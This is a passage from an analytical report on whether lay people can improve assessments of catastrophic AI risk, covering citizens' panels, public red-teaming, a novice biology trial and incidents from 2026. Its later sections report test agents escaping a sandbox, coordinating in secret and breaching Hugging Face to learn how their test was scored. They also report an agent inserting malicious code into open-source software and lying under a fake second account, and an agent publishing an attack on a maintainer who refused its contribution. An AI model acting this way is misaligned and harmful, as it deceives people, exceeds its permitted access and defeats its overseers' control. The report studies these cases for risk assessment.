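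The Swiss survey suggests that lack of interest does not explain why the subject gets so little attention in these discussions. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21% of all answers). The assembly's 40 members came from these respondents, yet none of their five issues is about losing control of AI.

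In the preamble to their proposals, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the members wrote that they don't want AI to take decisions in their place, and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide things autonomously. This wording is broad enough to cover both the fear of an AI that resists being switched off and the wish to have a human handle an insurance claim. The members did not turn the idea into a proposal. One possible reason is that they had to address proposals to Swiss society and Swiss politicians, who can set up a retraining fund more easily than they can restrain a laboratory in California. The briefing may be another, since the centre's summary of Salathé's introductory talk covers the history of AI, how it works, the computing power and energy it needs, and open models, but does not mention loss of control.

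The Belgian panel and the Stanford forum both discussed subjects relevant to catastrophe. The Belgian panel discussed defence and security, but its members mostly considered Europe's position against its rivals. The Stanford forum discussed human approval of an AI agent's actions, but its participants were thinking of mistakes with one person's money or health.

The Brussels jury and the EU panels excluded the option of not using or not developing the technology. This option matters far more for a catastrophic risk than for virtual shopping, and Cremer and Kemp accused specialists of leaving it out. If organisers asked the public about catastrophic AI risk in the form "how should we develop this safely?", they would repeat the specialists' omission and could then say that the public had agreed with it.

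## Public exercises on AI risk itself

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked their worries about AI. The American non-profit ran it over two weeks in June 2023, five months before the People's Panel met in London. It wanted to learn which risks the public thought someone should measure, so that researchers could write evaluations for them, meaning tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with some of the participants and replying to the results.

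### Ranking by pairs

The sample matched the US census by age, sex, income and region. On a website called All Our Ideas, participants answered a question about making AI safe for the public by choosing between pairs of statements, each a possible ending for the words "I want to make sure…". They could also add statements for others to vote on. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 by the organisers and 44 by participants. That makes 9,180 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge, so the software combined everyone's votes into a score for each statement. A score of 67 means, roughly, that a statement would be chosen over a random other statement 67 times out of 100.

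The top statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". Sufficient regulation came next with 66. Getting rid of regulation and letting AI "run wild" came last with 20.

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance, which are all ways of handling risks, ranked highest. Misuse, which includes scams, surveillance and weapons-making, was fourth. "Advanced AI", meaning systems that take over or develop survival instincts, was sixth, ahead of bias and of damage to jobs and democracy. These Americans therefore did not dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction, though the category's score was an average of only ten statements, so one badly worded statement would have lowered it.

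Wording affected the scores. The statement with the third-lowest score, 35, was that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons. Voters who wanted regulation may have rejected the comparison, doubted the danger, or disliked being told what to think in a statement that did not fit the question. The score does not distinguish between these reasons.

It also cannot show how likely people thought any of the risks were. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible and someone who thinks it is likely but unstoppable could both vote for clearer explanations of chatbots. Every statement completed a sentence beginning "I want to make sure", so the exercise collected preferences by design. This fits the aim of the Collective Intelligence Project's wider programme, which *Alignment Assemblies* describes as involving the public in defining what "good" is.

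All five of the top statements came from participants. The Citizens Foundation, the body behind the website, cites this in *AI Risk Prioritization* as proof that the public "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it expanded it". Participants wrote about a third of the pool and would have taken all five top places by luck only about once in 330 times, so other participants did prefer what they wrote. But the organisers had written their statements to correspond to particular evaluations, while participants were free to be general. One of the winning statements was that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", which is hard to vote against and doesn't help a tester decide what to test. The top statement raised over-reliance, which OpenAI had already discussed in the technical report it published with GPT-4 that March.

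The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, giving the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Excluding this makes sense in a search for evaluations, because no test of a model can carry it out. But the list was supposed to show what the public wanted for its safety, and readers cannot tell where this view would have ranked. The Brussels jury's organisers excluded the same option.

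### What OpenAI did with the ranking

Six participants then talked about their own experience at a roundtable with OpenAI staff. One woman, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has made people stop memorising routes. She feared that AI would likewise make people stop thinking independently, and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap." She could observe this in herself, but she could not know from her own case how common the effect is or how long it lasts.

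Another participant worried that AI would become better than people at every decision, so that governments and others would rely on it and people would lose control over their lives. This could happen without AI turning against people. Researchers had already described such a pathway, but the participant's account of losing control is more specific than anything in the ranking, and it came from a conversation that the votes could not have recorded.

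A third man had thought he was teaching his chatbot, but learned during the meeting that chatbots do not generally update themselves from their conversations. His mistake was useful to OpenAI, because a company that wants to know whether users understand its product can learn more from one such misunderstanding than from a vote in favour of understanding.

There is little sign that the exercise changed any evaluation. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended new tests for over-reliance, such as comparing how often people accept the same false information from a chatbot and from a person. OpenAI agreed that the problem needed "more thorough evaluation" and pointed to what it had already published, but it did not name a new test, a date or a person responsible. The organisers conceded that the public's main concerns were about governance and went beyond what evaluations can cover.

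Their case for testing over-reliance also rests on an ambiguous vote. The winning statement combined two goals, that people understand AI and that they not rely on it too much. Many voters may have chosen it for the first goal, since the separate category about damage to skills such as critical thinking came only twelfth out of 15. The roundtable supports the recommendation better than the ranking does.

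OpenAI continued to seek public input, but for a different purpose. According to *Collective Alignment*, an OpenAI event notice, the company formed a team to collect outside views and use them to shape how its models behave. This makes sense if the public's contribution is a preference about what a chatbot should say, but it does not give the public a part in working out what could go wrong.

### Experts, models, then citizens

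The Odyssean Institute, a small charity that has operated since 2022, wants to bring citizens and specialists into a single assessment of catastrophic risks. Its white paper, *The Odyssean Process* (2023), proposes doing this in stages. Nearly all the information about the process comes from the institute itself.

It begins with a horizon scan, in which specialists look for developments and dangers that others have neglected. The specialists make their judgements using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), according to the Odyssean Institute's funding proposal, *Exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy*. Each specialist studies the question, makes a private estimate and then sees the others' anonymous estimates. They discuss the reasons for the differences, which the Delphi panellists did only in writing. Each then makes a second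 private estimate, and the organisers average these.

The modelling stage uses methods known as decision making under deep uncertainty, which suit cases where specialists cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model to use. The modeller tests each policy against many possible futures and looks for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future.

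In the virus example, suppose the government can afford only one of two measures. Better safeguards on the AI model would cut the chance of getting past them from 50% to 10%. Stricter checks on DNA orders would cut the chance of obtaining the materials to 5%, which would bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 20,000. If the chance of obtaining the materials is now 10%, as the assessors think, the safeguards would do better, bringing the risk down to 1 in 50,000. If it is 50% because the worker is right about the night shift, the safeguards would only bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The checks are therefore safer if nobody knows who is right, because they lead to the same risk either way.

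A policymaker can make this comparison without deciding whether to believe the worker. But somebody has to include her version of events among the futures, and a model will not generate it if all its builders assume that DNA firms read their orders. The institute cites Dutch flood planning as a success for these methods. Flood planners disagree about how high the rivers will rise, but they agree on what a flood is and how water gets over a dyke. Specialists in catastrophic AI risk don't have that level of agreement about their subject.

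Finally, a citizens' assembly considers the results. In the institute's example of a metro line, about 100 citizens would identify their values, possible solutions and uncertainties, and use the modelling to find plans that meet several of their criteria at once. The institute says the assembly makes the final decision.

The proposal also claims that deliberation helps to ensure that "weak but crucial signals are not lost", and that the process moves back and forth between citizens and expert forecasts. If so, citizens could change the estimate as well as comment on it. This is the most interesting part for anyone who thinks lay people have relevant knowledge, but it is also the easiest to leave out when time or money is short, because the specialists would have to redo some of their work.

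### Who controls the model

One reader of the 2023 announcement thought the design had "a single point of failure". In older kinds of citizens' panel, the reader argued, everyone involved can understand the process and check that nobody has manipulated it, but ordinary members cannot check sophisticated statistics. Whoever builds the model could therefore neutralise the democratic stage, even without telling the members anything false. The reader, who had not studied the white paper in detail, suggested letting the citizens oversee the modelling or giving them models from several competing teams.

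The institute replied that the public could deliberate alone before seeing the specialists' findings, so that the findings would not shape people's initial values. Citizens would also help define what the modellers should optimise. The briefing would include an explanation of the limits of models, and the institute said specialists in deep uncertainty are unusually alert to the danger of mistaking a model for reality.

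Deliberating first would help with framing, because citizens who have already asked about careless hobbyists will notice if the model includes only terrorists. But they still cannot tell whether the modeller has given hobbyists a sensible probability, and being aware of the danger does not stop a modeller with an agenda. Competing teams would do more, because each would have a reason to find the others' mistakes and explain them in plain language. The institute did not take up the idea of competing teams in its reply. It said it had worked out its answer with Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the two Brussels panels that Petit and Oleart accuse of citizenwashing.

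Another reader supported the general aim but doubted that deliberation suits catastrophic risks. Citizens' assemblies have done well on moral questions such as abortion. But British planning gives local people a lot of influence, and this reader thought the results had been bad because residents notice the disruption from a new building more than its benefits to everyone else. The institute answered that catastrophic risks are even more of a moral question, since someone has to decide whom to protect first and which dangers are worth accepting.

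That is a good reason to use the assembly to learn what the public prefers, but it does not support the claim about weak signals. The reader also asked for examples of decisions the process had improved, and the institute said that nobody had yet combined all three components.

### The first full run

The institute first tried only the expert stage. In March 2024, 33 specialists looked for neglected tipping points that could make essential systems fail one after another, a subject much wider than AI. In a funding request from that time, the institute estimated a 75% chance of completing the modelling and the assembly. Money was a constraint, as the institute had secured £9,000 for the pilot but estimated that an expert panel would cost about £12,000 and an assembly £50,000 or more.

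The first run on AI risk began in February 2026 with foresight exercises by specialists. The main phase, a citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, is due to conclude in November 2026, according to the Odyssean Institute, which plans a documentary about it for early 2027. The assembly had not published an outcome by early October.

According to the announcement, the public will deliberate on the specialists' findings, which will limit the influence of vested interests and polarisation. It does not mention the public deliberating before they see the findings, or the results going back to the specialists afterwards, though the organisers may have planned both. If the institute publishes the specialists' conclusions from February alongside their views after November, readers can see which hazards, pathways or probabilities the citizens changed. That would be much more informative than a list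 of recommendations alone.

The Odyssean Institute's own blog article *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises many advocates for treating democratic governance of AI as a cure-all "without clear mechanisms or authority". The institute has a more detailed mechanism than most, but its announcement does not name anyone who has promised to act on the assembly's conclusions.

### Asking a billion users

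Hélène Landemore, whose argument that inclusive groups make better decisions influenced Cremer and Kemp, wants to consult far more people. Landemore (2023) called for global, democratic ways of governing AI in addition to new government agencies, and she advised the OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to test methods of public input. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a plan published in August 2026, she writes that in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible would be best. Because there may not be time for that, she proposes starting with something faster.

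Chatbots would first interview people around the world and combine their answers into an interim statement of what AI should and should never do. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI already reach hundreds of millions of people each, so she thinks this could be done in months. Participants would then discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. The last stage would be local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

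In Landemore's examples, the chatbots would ask people what, "if anything", they want from AI, which uses of it they would forbid outright, and who should be in charge of it and on what principles.

All of these questions are about what people want. The words "if anything" leave room for people who want no AI, which is an improvement on the 2023 ranking. Some answers would still contain facts, since a person who says that AI should never decide benefit claims may be thinking of a claim it got wrong. But none of the questions is about what has happened to people, what they have seen at work, or how they think a catastrophe could start. Landemore accepts that world leaders need to protect people from extinction, and presents "what AI is for" as the larger underlying question. Under her plan, the same specialists as before would estimate the danger.

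She acknowledges several weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with a values survey covering 88 countries, in which the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to be less morally diverse. Companies would control the models that turn the public's answers into a text. She suggests having several models debate each other and leave a record, though she notes that a few companies would still own them all. People would also be giving their views on who should govern a company to that company's own product.

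On representation, she replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This argument works reasonably well for a statement of values but badly for a risk assessment, because a danger left out of the first draft may cause harm before anyone adds it.

Landemore thinks the public can improve results as well as make them legitimate. Her evidence is a 2023 exercise run by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on these principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the company's standard model. This is a better test than most public exercises get, because it compared the outcome with an alternative. It shows that public preferences can produce a fairer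 chatbot, but not that the public can spot a hazard.

Another of Landemore's examples comes closer. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. The first question is factual, and users are best placed to answer it. Her consultation could easily add similar factual questions, such as whether people have seen an AI system do something dangerous that its makers may not know about.

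Scale would then matter more than it does for wishes. If one user in 1,000 had relevant knowledge, 900 million users would include 900,000 of them, whereas a panel of 40 would probably include none. But if one user in 100 sincerely reported a danger that did not exist, there would be nine million false reports, ten for every true one. A summary of what most people agree on would leave out both the true and the false reports. Somebody would have to pick out the unusual reports and check them to find the true ones.

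## Users, novices and victims as sources of evidence about AI risk

Some people outside the AI companies have already supplied facts about what AI systems do, without the kind of consultation Landemore proposes. In 2023 visitors to a hacker convention looked for faults in chatbots. In 2025 beginners attempted laboratory biology with and without a chatbot's help, and scientists tested what the beginners produced. In July 2026 a company and a student each caught an AI agent mid-attack, without knowing where it came from.

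### Testing chatbots in public

Red-teaming, a term from computer security, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. AI companies use staff and hired specialists to red-team their own models. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would also let the public test their models. They did so that August at DEF CON, the largest annual hacker convention. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models.

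Each participant had a short session at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges. Some challenges were about security, such as getting a model to reveal a number it should keep secret. Others were about false claims or answers that treated groups of people unfairly. Many participants worked in computer security, but the organisers also brought in students from community colleges.

Specialists try to break a model on purpose, but the organisers found that an ordinary user's mistake could be enough to make it fail. A person who mentions a false belief in passing may get an answer that builds on it. This finding was useful but not new, since Anthropic's researchers had measured in 2022 how readily models agree with their users.

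It is hard to tell whether the participants found any fault that staff had missed, because that would require each company's private list of faults known before the event. The challenges also limited what participants could find. They could supply new examples of false claims, but the organisers had already decided that false claims were a problem. A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, combined the search for faults with discussion of how AI might be useful in Black people's lives, so participants could more easily name a harm that was missing from the organisers' list.

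Practitioners probably have the best chance of finding what an AI company's staff have missed. In January 2024, election officials and other specialists convened by the AI Democracy Project put voters' questions to five leading models and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Each county's election officials already know its rules, which an engineer at an AI company would have to look up for thousands of counties to check the same answers.

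None of these events was about catastrophic harm. An organiser can't sensibly ask the public to extract instructions for a weapon, and few participants could tell whether the instructions would work. Public events are also too small to reliably find very rare faults. A set of 17,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, but under a 2% chance of revealing one that appears once in a million.

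Everyday use produces far more conversations than any testing event, so users will come across some rare faults first. Most chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer, but companies say little about what they do with the reports. People who search for faults without a company's permission can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service, even if they mean well.

### Novices in a laboratory

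Someone has to follow a chatbot's laboratory advice to find out whether it works. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' practical experience of the techniques involved. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

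The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Staff tested the samples without knowing which group they came from.

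Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with some parts. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, though that gap could be due to chance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence. The 95% interval ran from 0.69, which would mean that AI made completion less likely, to 2.35.

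The researchers measured what the novices could do, not how dangerous they thought AI was. Their performance is evidence about catastrophic risk because many of the worrying pathways depend on what an untrained person can achieve with a model's help. A virologist knows which steps are difficult but can no longer attempt them as a beginner. Before the trial, specialists in the subject and superforecasters wrongly predicted that 12% of the internet group (about nine people) and 27% of the AI group (about 21) would complete the sequence. The specialists also expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, because people normally learn the technique from a mentor, but more than half of those without AI managed it.

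Asking the novices for their opinions would have given a different result. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that beginners learn manual skills better by watching than by reading, and that they often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

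An assessor could apply the trial's result to the virus example. If the 5% chance of success in the laboratory is the figure for a beginner without AI, and AI multiplies it by 1.3, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,600. The ends of the interval give 1 in 14,500 and 1 in 4,300. The DNA worker's report about the night shift, if true and typical, would have a larger effect, raising the risk to 1 in 2,000.

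The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also provides little evidence about exceptional people. If one determined beginner in 500 could build a dangerous virus with a model's help, a large population would include many such people, but a group of 77 would probably include none.

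Some of the limits make the real task look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project. Others make it look harder, because participants couldn't study at home or ask a friend and had only eight weeks, whereas someone planning an attack could take years.

The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. They expect users to become better at getting help from models too. An assessor would therefore have to repeat the trial regularly, although each trial needs a laboratory and about 150 people for a whole summer.

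### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some agents reached the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after inferring that it might hold material about their test.

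The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to the agents' test and advised that it need not stop |
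| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
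| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same agents |

OpenAI saw its agents misbehave weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders handling incidents did not grasp at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

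When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of what the agents did inside OpenAI, but according to the later report, the alert of 19 July was about attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made the link the next day, when it found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address.

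In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the same events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. He dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the report does, but agrees that OpenAI recognised its own role only during the second conversation. OpenAI would probably have made the link eventually, since it already had the credentials, but Hugging Face's records let it do so within a day.

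Hugging Face's security staff are specialists, but they were not assessing OpenAI's models. They noticed the attack because it happened on their servers, much as the Woburn residents noticed a harm on their own streets that nobody was counting. AI tools that sort through security data raised the first alarm, and the staff then used a language model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

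They were right that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but wrong about where it might have come from. Their announcement listed two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated and a freely downloadable model without safeguards, but not that a leading AI company might be running a test. The victim could observe what the agents did, but only OpenAI could see who had started them and why.

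Hugging Face also reported that when its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because their filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a downloadable model on their own computers. A filter that blocks attackers can therefore also slow down defenders, and a risk assessment that counts only the blocked attackers will overrate the filter. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in downloadable models, which it hosts, so it would not fully meet Krick's standard of impartiality. But anyone can test the claim by submitting similar data to the same commercial models.

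### How far outsiders could check

In late July and August, two staff from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They read messages and transcripts in which the agents had recorded their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including some that recognised it was outside their task.

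METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' goal. In July OpenAI had said that they were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. This matters to an assessor because storing the answers more securely would not have removed that goal.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The investigators had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that some of their editing was influenced by whether a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, although they stand by their conclusions. The account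 of what OpenAI's staff knew before 16 July therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own statements, although CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in, helped to check OpenAI's key findings.

The attack killed nobody, but it is relevant to catastrophic risk because some pathways to a loss of human control include the same steps: agents go beyond their instructions, they cooperate without permission, and their developer does not notice in time. Assessors estimating the chance of the last step now have one real case. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended and four days after the victim announced it. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but they were not running during the test.

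One of METR's investigators wrote about the attack in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigator calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. A single case shows that such an attack can happen, but it gives little idea of how often attacks will happen or whether one would become a catastrophe.

### The student who took an agent for a hacker

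In the last week of July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. It ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

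In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a free network-scanning program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies had rejected him for internships. He noticed the malicious code and posted a warning.

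The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account to support its claim. Demir did not give in, and the attempt failed. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters, whose story NDTV carried as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

AISI credits a volunteer maintainer with catching the code and refusing to approve it. It also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. A later account in SC Media (2026) says that Demir warned the maintainer. The student therefore seems to have spotted the danger, and the maintainer had the authority to keep the code out.

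AISI detected the agent independently of Demir. On the morning of 28 July its security team saw unusual data leaving one of its test systems, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. Demir must have posted his warning before then, because the agent was still running and could answer it. He learned that he had been arguing with an AI system only when AISI contacted him.

Like Hugging Face, Demir recognized the attack but misidentified the attacker. Without AISI's records, the case would have looked like the work of an ordinary human hacker, and nobody would have counted it as evidence about AI. Records can also mislead. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that says AISI developed the AI, although the model was Anthropic's. An assessor who used the summary to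 compare developers would attribute the incident to the wrong one.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. It does not yet know whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people or thought they were part of the exercise. Demir was reading that page because he needed something for his CV, so his warning shows that human review can work but not that it usually does.

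If a risk estimate assumes that a careful human reads every change to open-source code, the volunteers who review that code can say whether anyone still has time to. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), AI agents have been flooding popular projects with poor contributions, and people who run smaller projects fear that they will be next. Like the DNA worker who knows what the night shift does, these volunteers see the work firsthand, and an assessor could check their claims against each project's public record.

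### When nobody has the records

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting tool Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent because the project did not accept contributions from agents. An agent then allegedly published a blog post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, he asks what would happen if an agent found something truly compromising about a person and used it for blackmail. He has no evidence that this has happened, but he proposes a pathway that an assessor could investigate, as the hospital cleaner did with the careless hobbyist.

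It is less clear that the blog post was the agent's own idea. Willison (2026) thought at the time that an agent might well write such a post by itself, but pointed out that a person could easily tell one to. Shambaugh could show that the post existed and that it followed his refusal, but he would have needed the agent's instructions and transcripts to establish whether a person had asked for it. OpenAI and AISI had such records in the July case, whereas in Shambaugh's case whoever ran the agent had them.

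## What the cases share and whether they carry over to catastrophic AI risk

Scott Shambaugh could see what an AI agent had published about him, but not whether a person had told it to. Most of the outsiders in the earlier cases also knew one part of a problem well and had to guess at the rest.

| Case | Outsiders | What they knew | How they knew it | What they corrected | How anyone could tell |
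|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbria, from 1986 | Hill sheep farmers | How fell sheep graze, and how they react to fences | Working on the fells | Advice on grazing, and the design of an experiment | Overgrazing followed, and the fenced sheep lost weight |
| 2,4,5-T, around 1980 | Farmworkers | Sprayers often could not follow the directions | Spraying | The condition "if used as directed", though officials never accepted the correction | Visits to farms would have shown it |
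| Woburn, 1970s | Parents and a clergyman | Several children in a few streets had leukaemia | Talking to neighbours | The lack of any investigation | The state counted the cases, but the cause is still uncertain |
| AIDS drug trials, 1980s | Patients and activists | Why patients shared pills, hid other medicines or stayed out of trials | Being patients, then years of study | Entry rules and bans on other medicines | Patients described what they did, and the ddI trial attracted too few of them |
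| MMR vaccine, from 1998 | Parents | When their child stopped talking | Living with the child | Nothing, since the vaccine was not the cause | Researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children |
| Extinction survey, 2022 | Members of the public | Nothing specific to the question | No relevant experience | Nothing | Nobody can tell yet |
| AI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face's staff and a student | An attack was under way | Seeing it on their own servers or on a public code page | OpenAI's picture of how far its agents had gone | The testers' own records matched |

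Every correction in the table began with something the outsiders had seen or done themselves. The MMR parents had also seen something, but their claim about the vaccine went beyond what they saw. Sociologists chose most of the older cases because the outsiders succeeded, so the table is evidence of how outsiders come to be right, but not of how often they are.

When the outsiders were right, other people could check their claims. Checking avoids part of a problem that Collins and Evans call the expert's regress. Onlookers can identify the real experts in a dispute only afterwards, when it is clear whose claims have won out, but politicians have to choose whom to believe before then. An inspector who visited a farm in 1980 could have checked whether there were any gloves in the shed without deciding whether the sprayer was an expert.

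### The argument for carrying the lesson over

The argument that similar corrections are possible for catastrophic AI risk has five premises:

1. The outsiders had direct contact with the thing under assessment.
2. The experts relied on untested assumptions about conditions or behaviour.
3. Events exposed the error.
4. Assessments of catastrophic AI risk contain assumptions of the same kind.
5. Some people who are not AI specialists have direct contact with the conditions or behaviour in question.

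If all five premises are true, we can reasonably expect that some of these people could correct an assessment of catastrophic AI risk. But several of them need rewording to fit the cases.

### Contact with one part of the problem

Each group of outsiders had contact with only one step in the chain of events that the experts were assessing. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, knew about sheep but not caesium. An AI assessment also consists of steps, so an outsider needs to know only one of them to be useful.

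Cumbrian farmers had another dispute with officials during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. According to a person interviewed for *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, officials sent out helicopters to look for half a million sheep they believed were missing from their count. It was May, the lambing season, but the officials were using figures from a June two years earlier. Farms have far more sheep in June, when the ewes are all there and the lambs are still with them. The interviewee said people tried to explain this but the officials "just wouldn't have it".

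This is one person's recollection, and the officials may remember it differently. If it is accurate, someone with no training in epidemiology corrected a number that the control of an epidemic depended on. This person needed only knowledge of the farming year to do so, and an official could have confirmed the correction by comparing a May count with a June one.

Direct contact doesn't stop people from being wrong about things they cannot see, as the MMR case showed. The premise should therefore be that the outsiders made a claim about a step they had direct contact with.

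### What exposed the errors

The experts in the successful cases relied on untested assumptions about upland soil, spraying and pill-taking. But an untested assumption can be true, or can be false without mattering much. The forestry crews absorbed little 2,4,5-T, for example, and pill-sharing did not overturn the result of the AZT trial. An outsider who points to an untested assumption has given a reason to test it, but has not shown that the assessment is wrong.

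The claim that events exposed the error fits the mistake about the soil in Cumbria, but it fits the other cases less well. In Woburn the event had already happened, and a count changed officials' minds. No event ever exposed the problem with the farmworkers' gloves.

The cases support the premise that somebody could check the outsiders' claim, not that events had to prove them right. This matters for catastrophic AI risk because a check can be done before any harm occurs. The 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory, for example, used a harmless virus and showed that specialists had expected too many novices to succeed. Testing assumptions can therefore lower a risk estimate as well as raise it.

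### The assumptions in AI assessments

Assessments of catastrophic AI risk depend on many assumptions about conditions and behaviour outside the AI model. An assessor may assume that suppliers check their orders, that volunteers read the code they approve, or that a company notices when its agents leave a test environment. The events of July 2026 showed that the last assumption can be wrong.

Outsiders often struggle to find the assumption that needs correcting. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues gave a probability of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks without agreeing on a pathway. An electricity engineer who reads that figure has no stated assumption about substations to correct. If the assessors published a chain of steps with a probability for each, she could look for the step she knows about.

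The panel itself had little direct experience of some of the relevant conditions. Of the 227 members whose employer the study lists, nine worked for companies that develop the most advanced AI and 12 for governments. Most of the others presumably knew about company safeguards and emergency plans from reading about them.

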